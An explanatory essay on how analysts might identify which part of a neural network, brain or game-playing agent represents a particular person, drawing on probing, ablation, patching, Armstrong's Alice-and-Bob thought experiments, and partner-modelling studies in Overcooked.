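# Finding Which Part of a Learned System Is Its Model of a Particular Person

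## What it means to find a person's model inside a learned system

A learned system is one whose inner workings were shaped by training or experience rather than written by hand. Artificial neural networks and brains are both learned systems. Many learned systems deal with people. For example, a chatbot adjusts its answers to its user, a game-playing program adapts to its partner, and a brain recognizes a friend in a crowd. If something inside such a system represents a person, it is the system's model of that person.

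A learned system's model of a person comes without a label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the designers of a neural network specify how it learns but not what it learns. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. Most methods for finding the model of a person come from that field or from neuroscience.

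Suppose a system predicts what a man called Bob will do, answers questions about him, or gives him advice. An analyst can inspect the system's internals and wants to identify the component that is its model of Bob. A component here can be one neuron, a set of neurons, a pattern spread over thousands of neurons, or a circuit, meaning several parts and the connections between them. What would the analyst have to show to establish that a component is that model?

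### Readable, used, about

An analyst might claim that facts about Bob can be read from a component, that the system uses the component when it deals with Bob, or that the component is about Bob in particular. People easily move from one claim to the next, but each needs different evidence.

Readable information is the easiest to find, because anything that Bob affects carries some information about him. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissive sense of "representation" in which any internal state represents whatever it reliably varies with, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. But one state varies with many things at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds where a bright patch meets a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture, and the correlation alone does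 not pick out one of them. A component that becomes active whenever Bob comes up might equally track the word "Bob", the firm he works for, or men of his age.

The system also may not use the information an analyst can read from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. A system can also use information that is hard to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows both mismatches in networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, swapping the activity flipped the answer even though the count was hard to read there. In the last layer, the count was easy to read at the positions of the objects,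 but swapping the activity there no longer changed the answer.

A system can use a component to answer questions about Bob without that component being about Bob in particular. For example, the system might use a component that looks up facts about anyone for every question about Bob. Breaking it would ruin the answers about Bob, but also the answers about everyone else. To call a component the system's model of Bob, an analyst would want at least selectivity (it responds to Bob and not to other people) and invariance (it responds to Bob whether he appears as a name, a nickname or a photograph). An invented word game, in which a player called Alice has a model of Bob, is simple enough to allow three exact tests of whether a component is about him. Theories differ on what ultimately makes a component about one person.

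### Which person?

A famous person's name appears many times in the training data, and whatever a network learns about that person is stored in its weights, the connection strengths that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identified individual neurons in the language model Qwen2.5-7B whose suppression made the model lose its facts about one particular entity.

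A chatbot's weights usually contain nothing about the particular user, so the network has to build its picture of them from the conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looks inside the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Millions of people share any given combination of these attributes, so a component that represents that combination may describe a type of person rather than a particular individual.

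Characters in a text add a further complication because they can hold beliefs that the reader knows to be false. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running illustration a test in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is out. To follow the story, a system has to keep track of both where the chocolate is and where Maxi thinks it is. If there is a second character in the room, the system also has to keep track of which belief belongs to which character, which researchers call binding.

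The person being modelled may also be an unnamed partner in a game. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), agents play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and learn to adapt to new partners although nobody built a partner model into them. They can learn about a partner only from what happens during the game. What they learn could be a model of that particular partner or just an estimate of the partner's competence.

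### The inside of a neural network

An artificial neuron is a unit that takes in numbers, weights them, adds them up and passes on a result, called its activation. The nearest equivalent in a brain is a cell's firing rate. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it.

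Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which every token has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. If h is the list for one token, the update at layer ℓ is

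h(after layer ℓ) = h(before layer ℓ) + what attention adds + what the layer's neurons add.

Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. In the text "Bob lost his keys, so he", an attention head (one of several that run in parallel in a layer) at the position of "he" scores the earlier tokens, gives "Bob" a high weight, and copies part of the information in the stream at "Bob" into the stream at "he". Information about Bob can therefore appear at several positions in the same sentence, so an analyst who claims to have found it has to say at which layer and token.

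A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of such a list. Its strength is the sum of the products of matching entries in the list and the pattern. For a stream of only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), and the pattern (0, 1, 1), the strength is 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. Such a strength might stand for "the user is a child" or "this concerns Bob". Several directions together span a subspace.

Analysts turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that networks store more features than they have neurons, so features must share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that each concept has its own direction as a useful approximation with known exceptions, so a network's model of Bob may not be a single direction.

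### Probing, ablating, patching, steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, such as whether Bob is at home or at work, given only the residual stream. High accuracy shows that the information is available to the probe, but it can overstate what the network has learned. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* used probes, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a classifier that used only the wording of the conversations and had no access to the chatbot. For gender, the probes scored 0.94 and the wording-only classifier scored 0.92. The chatbot may well have a model of its user, but those accuracies don't establish that it does.

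Ablation means switching a component off to see what the system can no longer do: silence these fifty neurons, then ask where Bob works. "Off" needs a definition. Setting an activation to zero is common, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the network, with no reason to be neutral. Alternatives are the component's average activation, or the activation it has on some other input. An analyst can also ablate a single direction w and leave the rest of the stream alone, by subtracting from h exactly as much of w as it contains:

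h(new) = h − (h·w / w·w) w.

Removing the directions a probe finds is a good check on the probe. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a puzzle-solving network. Probes could read many facts about the puzzles from the network, but removing the directions they found had about as little effect as removing random ones.

Patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. For example, an analyst runs the network on "Bob lives in" and saves a component's activation, then runs it on "Carol lives in" with the saved activation in place of the original, and checks whether the network now completes the sentence with Bob's town. What the experiment can find depends on the two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds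 components that treat Merkel and Biden differently. It misses any component that handles political leaders in general, because that component does the same thing in both runs. That suits a search for the model of a particular person. But a patch that produces Bob's town might have carried only the town's name, so the analyst should also test whether it carries other facts about Bob, such as his job or his dog.

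Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes. If the direction represents "Bob is angry", the model's advice on how to approach him should become more cautious. A simple way to get this direction is to average the activations over texts in which Bob is angry and subtract the average over texts in which he is calm. In the story of the chocolate, van Duijn and colleagues would shift the encoded belief from blue to green and see whether the model then answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard. If it does, the encoded belief probably helps cause the answer. They add that such evidence is still scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights. Steering is also imprecise, because adding one direction can change several features at once.

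### Bob, Carol and a drop of seventy points

Suppose a network correctly answers 90% of a set of questions about Bob and 90% of a matching set about Carol. An analyst ablates a component identified with a probe, then tests the network on the questions about Bob. As controls, the analyst also tests it on the questions about Carol with the same component ablated, and on the questions about Bob with a random component of the same size ablated instead.

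| Ablated component | Questions about | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Bob | 90% | 20% |
| Suspected | Carol | 90% | 88% |
| Random, same size | Bob | 90% | 89% |

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of performance that ablation removes, which is 1 − 20/90, or 0.78, for Bob and 0.02 for Carol. (If every question offered five choices, 20% would be the score from pure guessing, so no performance above chance would remain.) They score specificity as the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on the target and all the controls, which is 70/(70 + 2), or 0.97. Without the controls, the fall to 20% would show little, because crude damage to the network would also lower Bob's score.

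The component therefore matters for answers about Bob and hardly at all for answers about Carol, but Carol is only one other person. Suppose the analyst adds Dave, who works at Bob's firm, and Dave's score falls from 90% to 25%. Specificity drops to 70/137, or 0.51, and the component now seems to concern the firm. Or suppose every original question used the name "Bob", and the network still answers well after the same intervention when the questions say "Carol's husband" instead. Then the component probably recognises the name, and the knowledge about Bob is stored elsewhere. The table's original three rows are compatible with either explanation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports a claim about its effect under the conditions tested, but does not show that the analyst has found *the*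 mechanism.

The table also doesn't show whether a component is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the other candidates. One test is to patch the component from runs about Bob into runs about Carol. If the network then gives Bob's town, job and dog, the component was enough to change the subject, though it still needed the rest of the network to turn it into an answer.

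Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how a component can be necessary but not sufficient for an answer, or sufficient but not necessary. If the answer "Leeds" needs one component for "Bob" and another for "home town", each is necessary, because ablating either ruins the answer. Neither is sufficient, because restoring only one to a run that lacks both does not recover the answer. If the network instead holds two copies of its information about Bob and needs only one, each copy is sufficient but not necessary. Patching in one copy produces the answer, and ablating one copy changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that redundancy can cause this second case.

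Real networks do have such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components replaced about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. Brains also compensate, though more slowly. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly silencing a song area in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, while birds with permanent damage to the same area recover their song. An ablation therefore measures the combined effect of losing the component and of the rest of the system's response. If Bob's score had stayed at 90%, the analyst could not have ruled out the component.

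## Alice's model of Bob in a word game

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wanted machines to learn what people want. By 2018 he had concluded that observing behaviour would never be enough, and that an analyst would also have to examine the workings behind it and say what each part does. He tried this on two invented game-playing algorithms, both called Alice and both playing with Bob, in a two-part post that begins with *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* (2018). The Alice who plays a word game has a very bad model of how Bob thinks, and Armstrong asks what would justify calling it a model of Bob at all.

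### Money or love

A hand of poker shows why behaviour is not enough. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a hand in which Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards include a third king and two tens. Bob can beat her full house only if he holds the other two tens. An opponent with random cards would have a 1 in 990 chance of holding them, but Bob has been playing the hand very confidently. Alice can fold and give up the pot, or call, in which case the better hand wins.

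Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may see Bob's confidence and expect to lose, but want him and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants the money | call | fold |
| Alice wants to lose to Bob | fold | call |

Each action appears twice in the table. Seeing Alice call rules out two combinations of belief and desire, but both beliefs and both desires remain possible.

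Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π that specifies what the agent would do in every situation. So π = p(R). An observer who knows π perfectly still cannot recover R, because any R fits π if the planner ignores R and always outputs π. Every explanation also has an opposite that fits equally well. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. Someone who competently pursues a goal therefore behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since adding two minus signs barely lengthens a description, and the simplest explanations are useless ones, such as an agent that values nothing and just happens to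 follow π. To narrow down R, an observer has to assume something about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong.

In a related post, *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice* (2018), Armstrong accepts that a few more evenings with a human Alice would settle whether she wants love or money. One could see how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does after a glimpse of his cards. But anyone who interprets those clues already assumes that Alice works much as other people do. Without that assumption, an agent could want love and yet act in every situation like one that wants money.

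The theorem applies to an observer who has only the policy. Two algorithms with the same policy can still differ inside, and Armstrong's two-part post tries to use this difference. He hopes to find "model fragments" inside a person, which are brief judgements people make and then drop, such as "he's being silly" or "I didn't expect them to move to France". He says an analyst can find them by reading the internal model directly, by looking for regret and surprise (signs that events differed from the model's predictions), or by trusting certain statements people make when they have no reason to lie. Only direct reading can separate two algorithms whose outputs are identical, so his examples use it.

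### Two heuristics and a weight

The poker algorithm takes in Alice's cards, the shared cards on the board and Bob's behaviour, and computes

P_win = a · h₁(Alice's cards, board) + (1 − a) · h₂(Bob's behaviour).

Alice calls if P_win is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. The heuristic h₁ gives her chance of winning against a random hand, and h₂ estimates her chance of winning from how Bob is acting. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts.

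In the hand above, h₁ is 989/990, or 0.999. Suppose Bob's confidence lowers h₂ to 0.2. If a is 0.9, P_win is 0.92 and Alice calls. If a is 0.1, P_win is 0.28 and she folds. The switch happens at an a of about 0.38. Both versions of Alice seem to want to win, but they trust different evidence. Now reverse the inequality, so that Alice calls when P_win is *below* 0.5. She now seems to want to lose, and the version that trusts the cards folds while the version that trusts Bob's manner calls. Two of these four algorithms call and two fold, as in the table, but an analyst who has the code can apparently tell all four apart.

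That holds only if the descriptions of h₁ and h₂ are correct. The description of h₁ almost certainly is, because h₁ takes Alice's cards and the board as inputs, and its output rises as her hand gets stronger relative to a random one.

h₂ leaves plenty of room for interpretation. In the code, it is a number that falls when Bob looks confident and rises when he looks worried. (Armstrong's prose reverses this at one point, but the formula needs it this way.) If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, his confidence suggests a weak hand, so a low h₂ marks the hands she expects to win. The version of Alice that we first read as trusting his manner runs the same code and still folds when h₂ is low, but on this reading she is throwing away a winning hand to please him.

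Armstrong gives two findings that would count in favour of the original description. One is that h₂ learns in the right direction: when Bob turns out to have held strong cards, h₂ drops for the behaviour he showed, and when he turns out to have held weak ones, it rises. A simple rule of this kind would be

h₂(new) = h₂(old) + 0.1 × (result − h₂(old)),

where the result is 1 if Alice had the better hand and 0 if she did not. If Bob's confident manner goes with the better hand four times in five, h₂ for that manner drifts towards 0.2 wherever it began. Anyone who wants to call h₂ something other than a chance of winning then has to explain why the outcomes keep pulling it towards exactly that chance. The other finding is that h₂ also takes in Alice's cards and the board, and comes out higher when her cards are better. A mere gauge of Bob's mood would have no use for her cards.

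These findings are evidence about what h₂ measures, but much weaker evidence about whom it models. If Alice has trained h₂ on everyone she ever played, it estimates what confidence means in poker players generally, and it applies to Bob only because he is her current opponent.

### "Aquatic", one card

The word game is a variant of Codenames. Each card has a word on it, and one player, the Spymaster, knows which cards the team needs to pick. The Spymaster gives a single clue word and the number of cards it refers to, and a teammate guesses the cards. In Armstrong's example, Bob is the Spymaster, four cards remain ("Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice"), and only one is left to find. Alice has no time to run through every word Bob might say, so she starts work only once she hears the clue. Bob says "Aquatic", meaning the dolphin.

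Alice's algorithm has one working line. It contains a function, Bob_wordmap, that gives the distance between any two words as Bob supposedly thinks of them, and it returns the card closest to the clue:

answer = the card w for which Bob_wordmap(w, "Aquatic") is smallest.

Armstrong supposes that Alice's copy of Bob's map is wrong, and that learning from each new piece of evidence moves it further from Bob's real map. In a made-up example using distances from "Aquatic", each round of learning shifts every entry in Alice's copy one unit further from Bob's real distance.

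| Card | Bob's real map | Alice's copy | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| New York | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lice | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Comet | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Alice answers "New York", which is at least on the coast. Two rounds later, she would answer "New York" with even less hesitation and would consider the dolphin, originally her second choice, the least likely card.

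Armstrong himself questions whether Alice is trying to win with a terrible model of her teammate. The algorithm doesn't depend on what its variables are called, and "Negative_Bob_wordmap" looks like a better name for this one. Under that name, a low number means that two words are far apart in Bob's mind, so Alice knows that "New York" is wrong and picks it in order to lose. The pair of minus signs from the impossibility result has reappeared inside the algorithm, even though looking there was supposed to eliminate it. The test that helped with h₂ now supports the wrong interpretation, because learning makes the map worse.

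The new name doesn't fit these numbers perfectly. If we reverse the ranking in the last column, "Dolphin" is nearest to "Aquatic", as it should be, but the other three cards rank Comet, Lice, New York, while Bob's order is New York, Lice, Comet. This mismatch is only weak evidence for the kinder reading, because a player who wanted to lose would only need to know which card to avoid, and different made-up numbers would remove the mismatch.

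*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) states the objection in a general form. It distinguishes knowing an agent's behaviour (black-box knowledge) from knowing its algorithm (white-box) and from knowing both the algorithm and what each module does or means (structured white-box). Several algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and several sets of labels can fit the same algorithm. In a diagram with one module labelled "beliefs" and another labelled "preferences", we can often swap the labels, or replace them with an arbitrary word like "Tuna", without changing any of the arrows. Assumptions about how a module with a given label should behave rule out some labellings. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new observations arrive. Armstrong leaves open whether such assumptions could isolate a human being's preferences. A few might be enough, or beliefs,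 preferences and biases might be so entangled that even a large number of examples could not separate them.

### Three ties to Bob

Armstrong answers the renaming of the word map with requirements of this kind. Suppose Bob_wordmap is one part of a much larger routine, Bob_model, which is well connected to Bob: Alice uses it whenever she thinks about what Bob does, it becomes active whenever she sees him, and it is closely connected in meaning to her experience of dealing with him. Suppose too that the word map clearly works as a word map in other contexts. Armstrong suggests that we might then be able to say that Alice is trying to model Bob's thinking and failing, rather than losing on purpose.

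Under this answer, whose model it is doesn't depend on how good it is. The routine as a whole is called a model of Bob because of its ties to him, and the map has its role because of its place in the routine. Both would be true even if the map were wrong about dolphins.

The three ties don't contribute equally. Activation alone is weak evidence, because a face recogniser would become active whenever Alice saw Bob, and so would a note that he owes her ten pounds. Armstrong's "whenever" also doesn't require the part to be active only for Bob, so a routine for dealing with people in general would pass the same test.

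The way Alice uses the map helps more, and it provides the best reply to the renaming objection if she also uses it outside the game. An Alice who wanted to lose would also consult a model of Bob, to find the wrong card, so her use of the map in Codenames can't show whether a small distance means that two words are close or far apart for Bob. Suppose Bob is cooking and asks her for "the sharp thing". If Alice looks for the object with the smallest distance from "sharp", and has no reason to annoy him, then a small distance means that the words are close for him. It presumably means the same in the game. Anyone who prefers the name Negative_Bob_wordmap must now assume that Alice is trying to be unhelpful in the kitchen and everywhere else she relies on the map.

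Alice's use of a word map to interpret Bob doesn't show that the map is a model of Bob in particular. Many people play Codenames by asking what they themselves would have meant by the clue. One commenter on Armstrong's post about the non-human Alice thinks that people probably model each other by simulation, which would make this the normal case. Alice would then be using her own word map whenever she interpreted Bob, and it would be odd to call that map her model of him.

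So only the semantic link can make the routine about Bob rather than somebody else, and it is the vaguest of the three. It also comes close to assuming the answer, because the question was whether any part of Alice has a meaning connected with Bob. There are at least two ways to make it more definite.

One approach is to ask where the routine's contents came from. Alice's map gets worse with every round, but it does so in response to Bob's clues. If a hundred clues from Carol leave the map unchanged and a single clue from Bob shifts it, then the map is a record of Bob, even if an inaccurate one.

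The other way to tell whom the routine models is to look at what it connects to inside Alice. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) gives an example with two nonsense words. An observer suspects that an agent's symbol "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. Gavagai probably means a rabbit if the agent nearly always expects snark with it, and a cooked meal if the agent almost never does. Relations between symbols can count as evidence about the world because they developed through contact with it. Similarly, if Bob has a beard and Carol doesn't, an unlabelled part of Alice that leads her to expect a beard, a loud laugh and clues about the sea fits Bob better than Carol.

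A routine could have all three ties to Bob and still not be a model of him. Suppose only Bob has ever given Alice clues, and she has met him only at the games table. Her routine for interpreting *the Spymaster* is then used whenever she thinks about what Bob does, is active whenever she sees him, and comes entirely from her experience of him. It could be about Bob or about the Spymaster's role, and the difference would have no effect until Carol took over as Spymaster. Or suppose Alice keeps a single number for how much she likes Bob, which comes to mind when he walks in, reflects their history together, and determines whether she expects him to be helpful. The number is about Bob, but nothing in it corresponds to how he thinks, and most people would hesitate to call it a model.

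It is unclear how inaccurate Bob_model can be and still count as a model of Bob. In Armstrong's example, one part is wrong and the rest presumably works. If Alice were also wrong about Bob's job, habits and sense of humour, very little would connect the routine to Bob except that it grew out of her dealings with him. Armstrong says only that the routine must be "sufficiently clearly" a model of Bob, which makes it a matter of degree. Philosophers have competing accounts of how something can misrepresent its object and still be about it.

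Alice's model of Bob also makes it harder to find out what Alice herself wants, which was Armstrong's purpose. Another commenter on the same post objects that if she models Bob in any detail, the model will contain beliefs and preferences that are not hers. An analyst who found Bob_wordmap without its label could easily mistake it for Alice's own sense of which words go together.

### Does the map keep up with Bob?

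In September 2018, two months after the Alice posts, Armstrong proposed a more measurable standard in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018). An internal variable X is a symbol for an outside variable Y, within a given set of circumstances, if knowing X allows one to predict Y well in those circumstances. He suggests mutual information as one measure:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Let Y be the card that Bob means and X the card that Alice picks. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before X is known, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely cards, H(Y) is 2 bits. If Alice always picks the right card, knowing her pick removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | X), is 2 bits. If she picks at random, the mutual information is zero.

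But suppose Alice is consistently wrong. She picks New York when Bob means Dolphin, Lice when he means New York, Comet when he means Lice, and Dolphin when he means Comet. She loses every round, yet anyone who knows her habit can work out from her pick exactly what Bob meant, so the mutual information is again the full 2 bits. By this standard, a reliably wrong map is as good a symbol of Bob's meaning as a perfect one. This fits the idea that a bad model of Bob can still be a model of him. But the standard doesn't help decide whether to call the map Bob_wordmap or Negative_Bob_wordmap, and an analyst would still need to see how Alice uses it in the kitchen.

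The standard is more helpful when Bob is always Spymaster, because it makes every claim relative to a set of circumstances. Armstrong imagines a network that learns to sort pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. Within those pictures, its output is equally a symbol for "cat" and for "black", and he thinks there is no fact about which one it really is until someone shows it a white cat or a black dog. Similarly, a thermostat's internal variable follows the temperature in a laboratory. If someone leaves its thermometer in the sun or swaps the wire that leads into it, the variable still follows the current in the wire, so current is the better description of what it measures. If Alice has only ever played Bob online, the equivalent of swapping the wire is an evening when Carol logs in under his name. If Alice's routine carries on as before, it was tracking the account rather than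 Bob.

Armstrong added a warning in 2019 that prediction works for checking a candidate an analyst already has but is a poor way to find one. A superintelligence given everything that reaches Alice's senses could construct from her internal state a far better estimate of what Bob means than any she has herself. That estimate would reflect her inputs and the superintelligence's skill, but Alice would never have used it. The search can also fail in the other direction, because for almost any internal variable, someone patient enough can define a complicated outside quantity that happens to match it. Armstrong would have analysts first choose the internal variable by its role in the agent and the outside one by whether it makes sense on its own, then measure how well the two agree.

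A label can predict well even if it names something the agent doesn't have. Armstrong's 2020 post describes an agent that feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer could treat the combination as a single feature, call it "cold", and use it to predict the temperature correctly, although the agent has no such feature. Similarly, if Alice feels nervous and amused at the same time only around Bob, an analyst could label that mixture "Bob" and use it to tell whenever he was present.

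Some readers doubted the starting point. One commenter on the September 2018 post objected that starting with variables assumes most of the gap between symbol and meaning has already been closed, since people know how to use a cup long before they have a word for one. A reader of the 2020 post on human preferences asked what happens if *no* variable or module corresponds to "preferences", because the term is a summary that observers compute for themselves. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but replied that they might still prove a natural way to divide it up once someone had worked out what the word should mean. The same doubt applies to Bob_model. Armstrong wrote Alice himself, so he could give her a clearly separate routine named after Bob. Nobody has written out the algorithm for human brains, but he suggests that scans such as fMRI could partly take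 its place, since they show to some extent how a brain handles particular concepts.

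## Game-playing agents that learn about a partner

Unlike Armstrong's Alice, an agent that learns a game by trial and error starts without a routine for its partner. If it develops a model of its partner, that model comes from training and nobody has labelled it. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* looked for such a model in agents that learned to make soup with unfamiliar partners.

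### Two jobs in a small kitchen

In the game Overcooked-AI, two players share a kitchen of at most five by five squares. One job is to put ingredients in a pot, and the other is to fetch a bowl, fill it and deliver the soup. The researchers trained one player, the learner, with many partners who differed only in how many time steps they had to wait between actions on each job. A partner with waits of 1 and 9 is quick with ingredients and very slow at serving. The learner could not see these numbers, but at every step it could tell the partner which job to do.

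The learner is a recurrent network. It takes in the game one step at a time and carries a list of 128 numbers, its hidden state h, from each step to the next:

h(now) = f(h(one step ago), what the learner sees now).

Anything the learner remembers about its current partner must be in those 128 numbers. The researchers rewarded the learner for delivering soup, with extra reward early in training for steps such as putting onions in the pot. They never rewarded it for guessing how fast a partner was.

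With partners it had never met, the learner made more soup than a version without memory and a version that had trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at. To see whether its memory held partners' speeds, the researchers recorded hidden states from games with 46 partners and trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed at each job. At the start of a game, when the partner had not yet done anything, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the game went on. The main finding is that the probes did best on this learner, worse on the one that had trained with a single partner, and worst on one that had met many partners but could not assign their jobs.

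The single-partner learner is a useful control because its training never required it to tell partners apart. The probes' accuracy still rose for it, probably because a slow partner leaves pots half full and almost any memory of the game will reflect that. The same by-product presumably explains some of the probes' accuracy on the full learner, so only the difference in accuracy between the two learners is evidence of anything more. The researchers also tested the probes on new games with the same 46 partners, so a probe could have learned to recognise those partners without finding a general scale of speed.

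The researchers did not edit the learner's hidden state, so nobody has yet shown that the learner uses the information the probes read. They suggest a related future experiment in which a learner starts a game with its memory from an earlier game with the same partner. A more direct test would patch the hidden state along the probes' directions, using values from a game with a fast server in a game with a slow one. If the learner uses this information, it should start sending the slow server to serve, at least until it observes that the server is slow. Patching random directions should not have this effect.

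*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of experiment on a simpler system. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the moves of two small automata that react to each other. To predict well, the network needs a running estimate of each automaton's hidden state. Linear probes recovered both estimates almost perfectly, and the network kept them in separate subspaces. The researchers then overwrote one estimate with the estimate from a different sequence of moves. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an exact calculation gives for the edited estimate. The method failed for some other pairs of automata. This network also only predicts moves, whereas the learner in the kitchen has to act on what it has learned.

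### When there is something to gain

The title's "only when it matters" refers mainly to the learner that could not assign jobs. It met as many partners as the full learner, but its memory contained less about partners' speeds than the memory of the learner that had met only one partner. Knowing who serves quickly is less useful to a player that can't choose who serves.

The learner had to wait two steps between actions, and this speed mattered too. A faster learner settled on a way of playing that ignored its partner, and a slower one struggled to learn at all. Seeing the partner mattered less. In another experiment, the learner could see only its own square and what it was holding, while its partners ranged from competent to almost random. It still delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a learner trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

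Even a game that rewards only predicting other players may not produce a model of them. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), four agents guessed one another's next actions. Agents that trained together scored 9.97, which is nearly perfect, but agents that received no observations still scored 8.94, because they had settled on conventions and had nothing to work out. When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents that had fixed habits, the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.57. They then trained new agents with partners who repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, which made a prior convention impossible. Recurrent agents with the same architecture as before then learned to work out where their partners were in the cycle.

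An agent may also stop inferring who its opponent is if it is told. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if they cooperate throughout. Their agents played half their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which. They learned to adapt to an opponent within a game, and eventually to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start of each game, or removed the variety of opponents, the agents ended up defecting. The researchers observed only the agents' behaviour and did not probe their internals. Together with the kitchen results, these findings suggest that agents form a model of a partner when the best move depends on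 who the partner is and they can find that out only by playing.

### A network named "character"

Other systems have a place for the partner model by design. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built ToMnet, a network that watches simple agents collect objects on a grid and predicts what they will do. One part, the character net, converts each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up:

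e_char = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode n).

A second part combines e_char with the current episode so far to estimate the agent's present state of mind. A third part uses e_char and this estimate to predict the agent's next action. The researchers gave ToMnet no names or identifiers for the agents.

Here, an analyst doesn't have to search for the model of a particular agent, because the researchers designed e_char to be that model. The vector is about that agent because they supplied only that agent's episodes. The function f is the same for every agent.

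The character vector comes to hold whichever differences among the agents help to predict them, and the design doesn't determine what those are. In one experiment the agents came in three "species" (blind, sighted without memory, and sighted with memory), and each agent preferred one of four objects. ToMnet described each agent with eight numbers, in which the researchers at first saw little structure. After they added a penalty for storing more information than necessary, two of the numbers came to represent the species, two represented the preferred object, and four went unused. ToMnet also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls on its left and one that followed walls on its right.

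A label can also hide where a module's knowledge comes from. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, gave an Overcooked agent a module that estimates which skill its partner is currently using:

belief in a skill ∝ prior belief × probability of the partner's observed actions, given that skill.

The last term should depend on how this partner carries out each skill. The agent doesn't have this information, so the module uses how the agent itself would carry out the skill. A Codenames player does something similar when they interpret a clue by asking what they would have meant by it.

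Modules labeled as something else can also contain information about an opponent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one module to predict only the agent's own future rewards. A linear classifier could identify the agent's opponent from this module's output. It did worse with an untrained module of the same design, which is an important control because even a random recurrent network preserves some traces of the game. An analyst can therefore learn from a designer's label what a module receives and what its training rewarded, but still needs to test what the module represents and whether the rest of the system uses it.

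### When the player ignores the module

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied two agents competing for food in fog. A module produces a heatmap of the opponent's likely destinations, which goes into the network that chooses the agent's moves. If both start untrained, the early heatmaps are noise, so the network learns to give them almost no weight and rarely starts using them after they improve. The researchers therefore trained the module first.

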